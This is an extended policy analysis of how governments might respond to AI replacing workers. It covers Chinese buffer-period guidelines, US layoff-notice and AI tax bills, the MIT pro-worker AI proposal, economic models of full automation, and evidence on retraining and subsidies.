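Chen Bo, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, told 联合早报 that new technologies have often replaced workers quickly, while the industries that later employed them were slow to appear. Since nobody can say which industries AI will create, he thinks governments can do more for now by slowing the replacement of workers.

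Spacing out dismissals can reduce unemployment at the claims office. Suppose other local employers hire ten adjusters at the end of each quarter. If the insurer dismisses all forty at once, forty people are out of work in the first quarter, then thirty, twenty and ten, for a total of 100 person-quarters of unemployment. If it dismisses ten at the start of each quarter, only ten are out of work at any time, and the total is 40. The insurer would have to keep thirty more people on in the first quarter, twenty in the second and ten in the third. At $15,000 a quarter, those 60 person-quarters cost it $900,000, less the value of any work they do.

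If no other employer wants adjusters, the same schedule only postpones their unemployment. Delay therefore works best when it comes with training, or when the economy is creating jobs they can do.

*Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) gives some support to the concern about simultaneous losses. It followed American men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs after several years with the same employer. Over the long run, they lost the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings if national unemployment was below 6% when they were laid off, and 2.8 years' earnings if it was above 8%. Losing a job is clearly worse when many others are looking for one, but recessions differ from booms in many ways, so these figures don't mean that spreading out layoffs would halve the harm.

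Advance notice of a layoff can help workers even if it saves no jobs. *Mandatory Notice of Layoff, Job Search, and Efficiency* (Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2025) studies a Swedish rule that gave some older workers longer notice. These workers spent less time without work and found better-paid jobs, because they could search while still employed. Output fell while employers kept people they no longer needed, but the estimates suggest that the gain from better jobs was larger than this loss.

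American notice law has reached far fewer people. A 2003 report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, estimated that the federal notice law covered only about a quarter of the mass layoffs and closures in 2001, and that employers gave notice in only about a third of those covered. SB 951 adds information to this kind of notice but does not lower the size threshold or lengthen the warning period.

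Stronger protection can discourage hiring. Suppose the insurer expects agents to replace a new adjuster in two years, and it would then owe her six months' pay with no work for her to do. At $5,000 a month, it would owe $30,000. If she earned the insurer $1,000 a month more than her wage, it would gain $24,000 over the two years and lose $6,000 overall by hiring her.

Evidence from earlier laws fits this example. *Effects of Employment Protection on Worker and Job Flows* (Kugler and Pica, 2008) found that when Italy made dismissal more expensive for small firms in 1990, both hiring and departures at those firms fell by roughly 13% to 15% relative to larger firms. *Does Employment Protection Reduce Productivity?* (Autor, Kerr and Kugler, 2007) studied American states whose courts had made it easier to challenge a dismissal, and found that manufacturing plants there used more capital per worker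 and became less productive. It also found strong employment growth, which the theory does not predict, so its results are tentative. Still, the greater use of capital is a warning for AI policy, because making dismissal more expensive may encourage employers to buy machines instead of hiring people.

Young people would bear much of that burden. 朱 cites a study of Chinese job advertisements that found the most pressure on entry-level data-entry and routine communication posts paying 5,000 to 8,000 yuan a month. A buffer period would not help a graduate who finds no vacancy. 聯合新聞網 reported that 18% of China's urban workforce aged 16 to 24, excluding students, was unemployed in September 2026.

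Competition also limits how long a delay can last. A national policy, unlike a single union contract, stops the insurer's domestic rivals from automating faster, but a Chinese exporter still has to compete with factories abroad. China also wants its factories to adopt AI quickly. Rai reports that more than 30% of its larger manufacturers had adopted AI by the end of 2025. The guidelines promote further adoption but also recommend caution.

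### Who controls the pace

*实施就业优先战略“十五五”规划* (2026), China's employment plan for 2026 to 2030, makes avoiding the risk of large-scale unemployment a minimum requirement. Workers gain some protection from this because officials fear that mass unemployment could harm social stability. The protection is weaker when fewer jobs are lost, since a city government would worry much more about the closure of a factory with 4,000 workers than about the dismissal of 40 adjusters.

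Under the guidelines, officials decide which projects to assess and which industries should move slowly. Workers receive notice and perhaps training. A worker can challenge her dismissal, as Liu and Zhou did, but has no vote on whether her employer adopts AI. China's only legal union federation answers to the Communist Party, and the law does not protect a right to strike. A 中国青年报 commentary, *减缓AI替代冲击 释放就业发展新动能* (2026), calls for better consultation between companies and workers, but the buffer clause asks companies only to inform and support workers.

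SB 951 gives American workers no say either. Unionised private-sector workers can already make their employer bargain over how automation affects jobs and pay, and a notice naming the technology could help them prepare. But sixty days before a layoff, the AI agents are probably ready to do the work, and the union has little leverage left. The Chinese adjuster might keep her job for longer, but if the government decided that faster automation mattered more, she would have no contract or vote she could use to oppose it.

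## The proposal to build AI that complements workers

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue that governments should influence what developers build, so that AI makes people's skills more valuable instead of less necessary. Notice periods and dismissal rules, by contrast, are not meant to change the technology itself. At the paper's launch, David Autor said they wanted to change AI's direction, not slow it down, according to Broadband Breakfast's *MIT Professors Argue for 'Pro Worker-AI' Plan In New Paper* (2026).

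The proposal combines the two routes by using economic policy to change engineering. Public money, prizes and property rights would affect whether a developer builds a system that settles claims by itself or one that helps an adjuster settle claims she couldn't have handled before. Either system could do exactly what the insurer asks, so both would count as directly aligned, but they would affect the forty adjusters in the invented claims office very differently.

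### How technology changes the value of expertise

Expertise earns good pay when valuable work requires it and few people have it. Air traffic controllers and school crossing guards both protect lives, but in the United States controllers earn about $145,000 a year and crossing guards about $40,000, because almost any adult can learn to be a crossing guard within three days. A tool that makes workers more productive can therefore still lower their pay if it lets many other people do the same job.

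Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five categories. The examples here come from the claims office.

| Technology | Example | Value of adjusters' expertise | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting: workers do their present tasks faster | An app for measuring damage | Could rise or fall | Little change |
| Capital-augmenting: existing machines improve | A faster version of the app | Could rise or fall | Little change |
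| Automating: machines take over tasks | Agents that settle claims | Falls | Falls |
| Expertise-levelling: less expert people can do experts' tasks | A guide that lets call-centre staff assess damage | Falls, unless adjusters move to harder work | Could rise or fall |
| New task-creating: work appears that needs new expertise | A model that lets adjusters design flood protection for clients | Rises | Rises |

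Partly by definition, only technology that creates new tasks counts as unambiguously pro-worker. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, but Acemoglu and colleagues consider them closer to "more work" than "new work" because they required little scarce expertise. A government that wants to support pro-worker technology has to recognise it before its effect on pay is visible.

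The paper uses three imagined AI tools for aircraft mechanics to show how similar the designs can look. The first guides an untrained person through an inspection, so airlines no longer have to pay for a mechanic's training and certificates. The second suggests tests and repairs to a trained mechanic, who can then deal with faults she couldn't handle before. The third is a simulator that teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a growing trade with almost no existing workers to undercut. Only the simulator is clearly pro-worker, because the repair assistant would also help novices compete with experienced mechanics. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that tools like the simulator may be rare.

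### The task model

These categories are based on the task model, which Acemoglu developed with the economist Pascual Restrepo. It treats production as a list of tasks, each done by people or by machines. In its simplest form, spending is split equally among the tasks. The money for each task goes to the workers who do it or to the owners of the machines that do it, so the labour share equals the share of tasks that people do.

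Suppose an economy has 100 tasks and an output of $100 billion, and people do 60 of the tasks and earn $60 billion. Then AI takes over ten of their tasks, and the labour share falls to 50%. If output grows by 10%, to $110 billion, total pay falls to $55 billion. Workers as a group earn more than before only if output grows by more than 20%, to over $120 billion.

Automation that barely improves on human work may not produce much growth. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) cites Acemoglu's term for it, "so-so automation", which is good enough for firms to adopt but does little for productivity.

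New tasks can reverse the fall in the labour share. If 25 new tasks appear and people do all of them, people do 75 of 125 tasks and the labour share is 60% again. It takes 25 new tasks to make up for 10 lost ones because each new task draws spending away from the old tasks that people still do. If AI did half of the new tasks, the labour share would stay at 50% however many appeared.

The model simplifies a good deal. When a task becomes cheap, buyers may not buy much more of it and may instead spend more on tasks that workers still do. Labour's share of income would then fall by less than the number of automated tasks suggests.

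Some historical evidence suggests that new tasks matter. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had an occupational specialty that did not exist in 1940. The labour share rose during the first eight decades of the twentieth century despite extensive automation. Acemoglu and colleagues consider new expert tasks by far the largest reason that automation has not pushed the labour share towards zero.

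Labour's share of American national income fell from 58% in 1981 to 52% in 2016. Output had to grow by about 12% to keep total pay level despite this drop in share, and it more than doubled. Workers as a group therefore earned more, but many of those displaced by machines did not benefit. After 1980, automation mostly affected factory and clerical work, while many of the new jobs were professional, technical or managerial and often required a degree.

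### Tools already in use

Acemoglu and colleagues give five examples of potentially pro-worker tools in use or under development. Their best evidence concerns couriers with impaired hearing on a Chinese food-delivery platform. Couriers often have to phone customers to get into a building, and those who couldn't hear well completed fewer orders and received more bad reviews. In 2024 the platform added a program that converted speech to text and text to speech. The gap in reviews closed, and these couriers began to outperform their hearing colleagues, as one would expect from their greater experience.

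The case for the other tools is less certain. Engineers who use an assistant from Schneider Electric, an electrical company, reportedly complete maintenance reports in half the time. If the company needed no more reports than before, it could halve the hours engineers spend on them. The paper predicts that the tool will raise demand for engineers and electricians, but gives no data on their wages. It also describes AI search software at the American patent office. The software helps workers if examiners use the time they save for deeper comparisons, but if they do the same examinations faster, it may just save labour.

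Similar software can also serve opposite purposes. Empowerment Companion is an assistant that guides cleaners through a job and checks the result with a camera. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that it is technically similar to Amazon Flex, the delivery app that California's unions criticised. They classify only the cleaners' tool as potentially pro-worker, because its makers intend it to support cleaners' independence. They cannot say whether employers will eventually use it the way Amazon uses Flex. A public subsidy for the software would therefore need conditions on how employers use it.

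### Evidence on assisting and replacing people

Field studies show that AI assistance can help less skilled workers most. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support workers as their company introduced software that suggested replies. They resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Less experienced workers became faster and better, while the most experienced gained a little speed and lost a little quality. During software outages, workers who had used it still did better than before it was introduced, which suggests that they had learned from it.

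*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment in which 453 professionals did writing tasks, some with access to ChatGPT. Those with access took 40% less time and produced work that evaluators rated 18% better, and the gap between strong and weak writers narrowed.

This is expertise-levelling in Acemoglu and colleagues' classification. It helps beginners do what experts already do, so it may lower experts' pay. Neither study establishes that it created new tasks.

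*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) compared two designs of an AI tutor among nearly a thousand students at a Turkish school. One worked like an ordinary chatbot and would give answers, while the other gave hints that teachers had prepared. During practice, the chatbot raised scores by 48% and the tutor with hints raised them by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI, while those who had received hints scored about the same as that group. The hint-based design therefore prevented most of the harm to learning but did not improve unaided performance.

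Replacing people sometimes works better than assisting them. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky compared ways of dividing fact-checking between people and AI. The best arrangement let AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the rest, along with the AI's prediction. Nearly all the benefit came from automating the confident cases. Showing people the predictions helped very little, partly because people gave the predictions too little weight and made less effort when the AI seemed confident.

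That result complicates the case for the pro-worker proposal. An insurer that ran the same test on claims might find that its adjusters helped most when they handled only the hard cases, and conclude that it needed far fewer adjusters. The experiment measured accuracy over a short period, so it could not show whether people would keep the skill to handle hard cases once AI handled the easy ones.

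### Training AI to leave decisions to people

Some researchers try to build respect for human agency into AI directly. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Ellis, Myers and colleagues trained a programming assistant to increase its user's "empowerment", meaning her ability to bring about the changes she wants. The assistant learns to complete only the text it can predict with confidence, such as routine code, and to stop where the user's next choice is uncertain so that she can decide. An ordinary assistant may instead write a whole program from a guess about what she intends.

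In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and received 38% fewer of them. The method needs no ratings from users because it learns from existing text. However, it treats unpredictable text as a sign of an important decision, and unpredictability doesn't always match importance. For example, an adjuster's refusal of a claim may be easy to predict and still deserve her attention.

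*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) scores AI assistants' responses to simulated users on six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, avoiding manipulation of the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and keeping social boundaries. Overall, the assistants showed low to moderate support for human agency, with large differences between developers. More capable models were not consistently better, so developers may have to train for these behaviours deliberately.

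These projects protect a person's authority within a task, and a public buyer could require such tests. Neither project measures pay or how many people an employer needs. For example, an assistant could leave every important choice to the adjuster and still let one adjuster do the work of five.

### Why firms may prefer to replace people

Acemoglu and colleagues think the market supplies too few pro-worker tools, even though these should appeal to employers because they let people produce more. They admit that no authoritative estimates exist and rely on their informal impression of where investment goes. Their explanation begins with "rents", the part of a worker's pay that exceeds what she could earn elsewhere.

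Suppose an adjuster earns $7,000 a month but could earn and produce only $5,000 in another job. An AI system that does the same work uses $6,000 of computing and other resources. The insurer saves $1,000 by replacing her, but society uses $6,000 of resources to free a person who produces $5,000 elsewhere, so total output net of the AI's costs falls by $1,000. The adjuster loses $2,000, of which $1,000 is the insurer's saving and $1,000 is the lost output. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks with high rents, and add that managers may also automate to weaken a union.

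Developers have their own reasons to favour automation. The leading AI firms already sell automation software, start-ups design products that those firms might buy, and many computer scientists think the field's highest goal is a machine that outperforms people at everything. Workers can add to the problem by resisting tools that require new skills.

### Prizes, procurement and other policies

Two of the paper's nine policy directions use the government's power as a buyer, starting with healthcare and education. American government insurance programmes paid about $2.1 trillion of the $4.9 trillion spent on healthcare in 2023, and public money covers 92% of school spending. Governments could set goals for AI that supports nurses and teachers, and buy systems that meet those goals. Doing this well would require hiring AI experts, which is another of the nine proposals.

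Public money can change what institutions adopt. After a 2009 law introduced incentives for American hospitals to use electronic health records, and penalties for those that did not, adoption rose from about 10% to nearly all hospitals in less than a decade. It is harder to ensure that the technology they adopt is pro-worker. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest paying for care by nurse practitioners who use AI, and loosening the licensing rules that reserve tasks for doctors. By their own classification, this approach is expertise-levelling, so it would help nurses and patients but could lower doctors' pay.

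They also favour competitive prizes. Broadband Breakfast reported that Simon Johnson, speaking at the launch, cited a 2004 contest in which DARPA, an American military research agency, offered $1 million for a self-driving car. The contest helped start an industry that now includes the robotaxi company Waymo. This is an odd precedent for pro-worker AI, since the paper warns that driverless taxis could mean "the end of the road" for ride-hailing drivers.

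The contest's goal was also easy to check, because a car either completes the course or doesn't. Nobody could judge within a year whether a tool had made nurses' expertise more valuable. A prize could instead reward results that appear sooner. For example, a team might have to show that nurses using its tool can treat cases they previously had to refer, and that they perform at least as well as before when they work without it. Such a prize would exclude tools that erode skill, though it would not guarantee that hospitals hired more nurses.

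The other proposals are research grants, equal taxes on hiring and equipment, stronger competition law, a greater say for workers, and legal rights over expertise used to train AI. Those rights would let adjusters charge an insurer that wanted to train agents on their corrections, which would weaken the "Codifier's Curse" that Catalini and colleagues describe.

### When a complement becomes a substitute

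It is hard to predict whether a tool will help the people who use it. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Computers automated routine tasks in both jobs. Accounting clerks kept the more expert part of their work, and their pay rose while their numbers fell. Inventory clerks lost more of the expert part, so the job became open to more people but paid less. A forecaster who knew only that computers would take over routine work could not have predicted the different outcomes.

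Whether AI that complements workers preserves their jobs depends on demand as much as on design. If AI does 90% of the work on each insurance claim, an adjuster can handle ten times as many claims. An insurer with forty adjusters would then need ten times as many claims to keep them all fully employed. If cheaper service only doubled the number of claims, the insurer would need eight adjusters. A later version of the AI might also learn to do the remaining 10% of the work.

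Acemoglu and colleagues reply that automation must be almost flawless, while an assistant, like a stethoscope, can be useful even if it makes mistakes. They expect AI to be more effective at collaboration than at automation in most expert work. But a firm doesn't need a flawless system if errors cost it less than wages, or if somebody else pays for the errors. AI has also become more capable since the paper appeared in February 2026. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude "leads" has risen, which suggests that the boundary between assisting workers and replacing them can move within months.

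New tasks that need human expertise may also appear, as checking AI already has. To preserve the labour share, such tasks would have to keep appearing at least as fast as AI learned to do them.

### Restrepo's model of an economy with full automation

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, examines what happens if AI eventually learns every task. He assumes that some finite amount of computing power can replicate any human work, and that total computing power grows without limit. He also assumes that markets are competitive and that doubling both labour and computing power doubles output.

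The model distinguishes bottleneck from supplementary work. Growth depends on bottleneck work, such as producing energy or moving goods. If the quantity of this work stops growing, its price will rise without limit. Supplementary work, which Restrepo suggests may include crafts, hospitality and customer support, can stay at its present level while the rest of the economy expands.

If people alone did a bottleneck task, growth elsewhere in the economy would make that task more and more valuable, until automating it was worth almost any amount of computing power. All bottleneck work therefore ends up automated, though people may still do some of it alongside machines.

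From then on, the value of a worker's labour is the cost of the computing power it saves. If AI needs $3,000 worth of computing power to do an adjuster's work for a month, no firm will pay an adjuster more than $3,000 a month. People may still do some supplementary work, but only because they do it for less than it would cost to automate.

Under this cap, labour's share of income tends to zero as computing power grows. Suppose replicating all human workers would take 60 units of computing power, and the economy's machines supply 40. Labour can then earn at most 60% of income. If the machines' computing power grows a hundredfold, to 4,000 units, labour's maximum share falls to 60 out of 4,060, or about 1.5%. Output is then roughly forty times as high, while people's pay has not changed.

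Restrepo shows that workers' total pay would be at least as high as before AI, because they could otherwise leave and recreate the old economy among themselves. This guarantee fails if the recreated economy would have to compete with AI for scarce land or energy. Even if total pay does not fall, individual workers could do badly. Wages adjust gradually if computing power limits automation, but if firms already have the computing power and are waiting for better AI, a worker's pay can drop suddenly when AI learns the last of her tasks.

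People's leverage would shrink along with the labour share. With 4,000 units of machine computing power, a strike by half of all workers would reduce output by only about 0.7%. People could still work and earn wages, but output would barely fall if they stopped, which is what Restrepo's title refers to.

Pro-worker design would not protect workers permanently under these assumptions. A new task raises the value of human expertise only until AI can do it cheaply, and in the model AI can eventually do every task at some finite cost. Acemoglu and colleagues answer that such AI is probably distant, and that it would be foolish to plan for only one future. That is a good reason to build pro-worker tools now, even if Restrepo eventually proves right.

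### Human services and the bet on people

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) respond to Restrepo in *Discussion* by questioning whether computing power can replace all human work. People watch athletes partly to see humans struggle and achieve, so a faster machine would not provide the same thing. As people become richer, they also spend more of their income on healthcare, education and entertainment, where some may prefer a human.

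Restrepo anticipates part of this objection by asking whether parents would keep a sick child from a vastly superior AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. This is persuasive about medicine, where the result matters most, but much less so about sport, because audiences pay partly to see human effort.

Even a modest preference for human services would greatly increase what people earn. In the example with 4,060 units of income, if buyers spent 5% on services that only humans could provide, people would earn about 203 units, more than three times the 60 they would earn under Restrepo's cap. But that share would have to hold as the economy grew, and if a few people owned most of the computing power, it would depend largely on what they wanted to buy. A footballer might keep her leverage in such an economy, but a claims adjuster probably would not.

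Thompson and colleagues also doubt that computing power will grow as smoothly as it does in the model. The performance of ordinary processors improved by 52% a year in 1994–2003 but by only 4% a year in 2015–2018, although the chips used for AI have kept improving for longer. Full automation could therefore take decades to become affordable. But they are less optimistic than Restrepo about pay, because the owners of AI might gain enough political power to stop paying workers what their work is worth.

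In *Betting on Humans*, Leicht and Ball (2026) reject the certainty of predictions that work will end, though they do not discuss Restrepo's model. Past generations could not imagine most of today's jobs, and Leicht and Ball expect people to find new ways to be useful to one another. They also stress that the outcome depends on choices, such as whether developers spend computing power on fixing AI's weaknesses, which would leave less for people to do, or on improving its strengths.

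They want governments to let firms and workers try many arrangements, so they oppose job guarantees, mandatory reviews before layoffs and bans on automation. They would rather shift some of the tax burden from payrolls to AI investment and collect much better data on employment. If larger programmes need money, they would raise it through the corporate income tax, since nobody yet knows which companies will profit most.

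Their boldest idea is a temporary subsidy for junior jobs, which they would prepare now but not necessarily introduce yet. The simplest version would let an employer deduct 50% of a new worker's wage from its taxable income in the first year, and ten percentage points less each year over five years. American employers can already deduct wages, so the subsidy would have to be an extra deduction to have any effect. At the 21% federal corporate tax rate, it would save an employer $6,300 in the first year on a trainee adjuster earning $60,000, and $18,900 over five years. That is about 6% of her pay over the five years, which may not persuade an insurer whose AI agents already do a trainee's work. A tax credit worth half her wage would be far more effective, but also more expensive.

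Leicht and Ball acknowledge that employers might game the subsidy and that it would fail if firms did not want to keep human oversight. They think that if work does disappear, the subsidy could lead to broader support, including the job guarantees they now consider premature.

*Steering Technological Progress*, a paper that Anton Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz have circulated since 2020, examines when it is better to influence technology than to redistribute the money it makes. In the earlier example, replacing the forty adjusters saved the insurer $3 million a year and cost the adjusters $2 million, a net gain of $1 million. Suppose a different system that assisted the adjusters would produce a gain of $600,000 and leave nobody worse off. If society could compensate the adjusters at no extra cost, it should replace them and share the larger gain. But if each dollar of compensation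 cost $1.30 to deliver, paying them $2 million would cost $2.6 million. That would leave only $400,000 of the insurer's $3 million saving, so the assisting system would be better.

Korinek and Stiglitz find that as technology lowers the value of labour, steering technology becomes more worthwhile at first. Beyond a certain point the benefits of steering decline, because even a well-designed tool can add little to what people earn from work, and redistribution becomes the better policy. An adjuster's income would then depend mainly on how much a legislature was willing to redistribute to her from the owners of AI.

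## Bills in Congress to tax AI and support displaced workers

Between August and October 2026, Democrats in Congress introduced three bills to help people who lose their jobs to AI. Two would tax technology companies and spend the money on workers, and the third would lengthen unemployment benefits. The bills focus on income, training and new jobs, and let employers decide whether to automate.

### What the three bills would do

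Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act on 6 August. It would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so an AI claims agent that read a 3,000-word file and wrote a 600-word decision would process about 4,800 tokens. AI companies already count tokens to bill their customers.

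The tax depends on the tokens' value, not their number. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a company that develops, modifies or sells access to a large model would pay 2% of the market value of the tokens or 3% of what it charges for AI services, whichever is more. If the company sold the invented insurer $100,000 of services and the tokens were worth $60,000, the two amounts would be $1,200 and $3,000, so it would pay $3,000. In an interview quoted on TaxProf Blog, one of the bill's sponsors said the 3% charge stops companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token.

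These rates would apply while a measure of unemployment called U-4 stayed at or below 5%. Above 5%, they would rise with it. U-4 counts the officially unemployed plus people who have given up looking for work because they think there is none. The trigger avoids the weak point of the layoff-reporting laws, which rely on employers to admit that AI caused a layoff. However, a recession unrelated to AI would also raise the tax.

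Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without paying its developer. According to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Rep. Casar's office, 2026), the company using such a model would pay the tax, but only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. Tax officials would then have to establish why the insurer had installed the model, and the insurer could give the same convenient explanations it could give in a layoff notice.

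The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits to hire people in 17 fields, including childcare, housing and local news. Each job would have to offer at least 30 hours a week, health insurance and paid family leave, and a person would have to do its main duties. Up to a fifth of the money could pay for training.

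Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act on 24 September. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* lists the bill's three taxes: 5% of digital advertising revenue, a charge on AI use, and 50% of excess profits. The revenue would go into a fund that starts with $30 billion from the Treasury and repays that money over time, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). The bill would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of a worker's former wage for 26 weeks. An adjuster who had earned $5,000 a month would get at least $3,750 a month for six months. The bill would also pay for training in jobs that rely on human judgement, trust and physical presence.

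The charge on AI use is based on data volume, which is an odd measure of how much human work AI replaces. Leahey (2026), a tax columnist, points out that the bill defines a unit of "computational processing" as 10 kilobytes of data. An agent's written decision on an insurance claim could replace an adjuster's work and might take up only 3 kilobytes, while a short AI-generated video that replaces nobody's work might take up 10 megabytes, or a thousand units.

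The excess-profits tax would at first raise little from the companies that build the leading models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and pay no federal corporate income tax, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026). Much of the early money would probably come from large sellers of advertising. Kelly's office did not give Roll Call an estimate of the total revenue.

Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon followed in October with the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act. His bill would extend unemployment benefits from the usual maximum of 26 weeks to 52 if the unemployment rate reached 8.5%. It would also help people displaced by AI retrain for better-paid work. With unemployment at 4.0% in November, more than 7 million more people would have to lose their jobs before the full 52 weeks became available. AI could eliminate an entire occupation without raising the rate close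 to 8.5%.

An automatic trigger still has an advantage, because Congress would not have to agree on emergency benefits during a crisis, as it did in March 2020. An earlier bill, summarised by Sen. Bennet's office (2025), would also have added weeks of benefits automatically as unemployment rose. But longer benefits help only those who qualify, and graduates who can't find a first job generally don't. According to *AI Is Changing Work*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, about one in four unemployed Americans receives benefits.

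None of the three bills has become law, and all will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Casar's bill went to two House committees (U.S. Congress, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, 2026). Kelly's had no co-sponsors when he introduced it. The sponsors can try again in the next Congress, which will be friendlier because Democrats won the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Wyden will chair the Senate committee that handles taxes (Mayer Brown, *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress*, 2026). However, President Trump could veto a bill, and Democrats alone would fall short of the two thirds of each house needed to override him.

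Taxes on data centres may have better prospects, because some Republicans also want to cut the industry's tax breaks. Wyden has drafted a tax on data centres' revenue, partly to help affected workers. Senator Warner's narrower proposal would stop companies from immediately deducting the full cost of AI data centres and raise an estimated $29.9 billion over ten years, according to Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026). That is about $3 billion a year, enough to employ 50,000 people at $60,000 each.

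### How large a tax would have to be to save a job

In the two-firm example from LessWrong, an AI worker costs $1,000 a month and an equally productive person costs $5,000. A tax on the AI worker removes a firm's reason to replace the person only if it reaches $4,000 a month. At $3,900, the firm still saves $100 a month by choosing AI.

The tax can be lower if the person produces more. If she does the work of two AI workers, she costs $2,500 for each AI worker she replaces, so a tax of $1,500 is enough. In general, the tax has to equal $5,000 divided by the number of AI workers she can match, minus $1,000.

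| AI workers one person can match | Tax needed on each AI worker per month | Tax as a share of the AI's price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,000 | 400% |
| 2 | $1,500 | 150% |
| 2.5 | $1,000 | 100% |
| 4 | $250 | 25% |
| 5 | None | None |

Casar's 3% tax would add $30 a month to the price of the AI worker if the seller passed on the whole tax. A person would then have to match 4.85 AI workers to keep her job, instead of five. A 30% tax would lower the threshold only to 3.85. A small tax can therefore save jobs where AI is only slightly cheaper than a person, and any large firm may have a few of those, but it leaves an adjuster who matches only one AI worker about as exposed as before.

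The gap would widen if AI became cheaper. At $500 a month, the tax needed to protect an equally productive person would rise to $4,500, while a 3% tax would bring in only $15. Casar's rates would rise with unemployment, but they would have to rise more than a hundredfold to close the gap at the original price.

A small tax can still raise money, some of it from AI that replaces nobody, such as a program that helps adjusters read medical reports. But the tax on AI workers would not pay for the jobs they replaced. At $30 a month each, the tax on 167 AI workers would fund one public job at $5,000 a month. Funding a job for every person replaced would require a tax of $5,000 a month per AI worker, $1,000 more than keeping the person in her old job would have cost. At that rate, firms would stop replacing equally productive people, so there would be no AI workers to tax.

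Saving jobs and raising revenue are different aims that call for very different tax rates. Gordon and Patel similarly complain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that the debate jumped to "which tax?" before lawmakers had decided what they wanted to achieve.

### Economists' arguments about taxing automation

The standard objection comes from *Optimal Taxation and Public Production* (Diamond and Mirrlees, 1971). If a government can tax consumption and profits well, it should not tax the things firms use in production, because the tax leads firms to choose wasteful methods. In the example, a tax of $4,000 keeps a person doing work that AI could do with $1,000 of resources. If she could produce $3,000 a month in another job, society loses $2,000 a month.

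The objection depends on her being able to get that other job. If no one else would hire her, keeping her at work saves $1,000 of computing, and society loses no output from elsewhere. She loses some free time but keeps a wage. The case for a tax on automation is therefore strongest when displaced people cannot find other work.

When a company replaces a worker with AI, a tax on profits could raise far more than a tax on the AI. An insurer that replaced a $60,000 employee with $12,000 worth of AI would save $48,000 a year. If it kept the whole saving as profit, the 21% federal corporate tax would take $10,080, compared with $360 from a 3% tax on the AI. The insurer would still prefer AI under the profits tax. But that tax would raise less if competition forced the insurer to pass the saving to its customers, and large companies often pay much less than 21%. Ramzanali cites effective rates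 of 7.9% for Alphabet and 1.4% for Amazon. The sponsor quoted by TaxProf Blog says that revenue from a token tax grows as companies use more AI, while profits may have nothing to do with AI.

Supporters also argue that the tax system favours machines. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that labour faced an effective tax rate above 25%, while the rate on equipment and software had fallen to about 5% after the 2017 tax law. A modest tax on AI would offset part of that advantage. Jacobs reports in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb* that Senator Warren calls the existing tax breaks "effectively a tax penalty for hiring human beings". The Tax Foundation, a think tank, defends immediate deductions for equipment, arguing that investment eventually raises productivity and wages. Lower taxes on wages would also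 narrow the gap between tax rates on labour and equipment, without making AI more expensive.

Some economic models favour a tax on automation, but usually a low or temporary one. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) finds that a government should tax robots while workers who are too old to change occupation remain in the labour force, and stop when they retire. *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2023) estimates that the best tax would be between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value. Casar's starting rates are similar, though they apply to AI services. Costinot and Werning's tax is meant to reduce inequality a little at low cost, and would not keep most replaceable workers in their jobs.

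Governments may need new taxes in any case. Ramzanali, who supports Casar's bill, notes that about three quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour. An adjuster on $60,000 and her employer together pay $9,180 a year in payroll taxes, before any income tax. If AI replaced her and she found no other work, the $360 from a token tax would offset only a small part of the lost revenue.

### What retraining, subsidised jobs and cash achieve

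The evidence for general retraining is weak. In *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*, Fortson and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned people in 28 areas of the United States to three groups. The first could use basic services such as job listings, the second also got individual help from staff, and the third could get money for training as well. Over 30 months, people who got help from staff earned more than those with basic services alone. Access to training money did not measurably raise earnings further, although many people in the other groups found training elsewhere, which makes an effect harder to detect.

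*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) is more encouraging. It studied a programme that offered retraining and longer benefits to Americans who had lost their jobs because of foreign trade. Some government investigators approved more applications than others, so acceptance depended partly on luck. Workers who got in earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, but their annual advantage had disappeared by the end of the decade. An adjuster who retrained at 30 would therefore probably need to retrain again, though this might not matter to one who retrained at 50.

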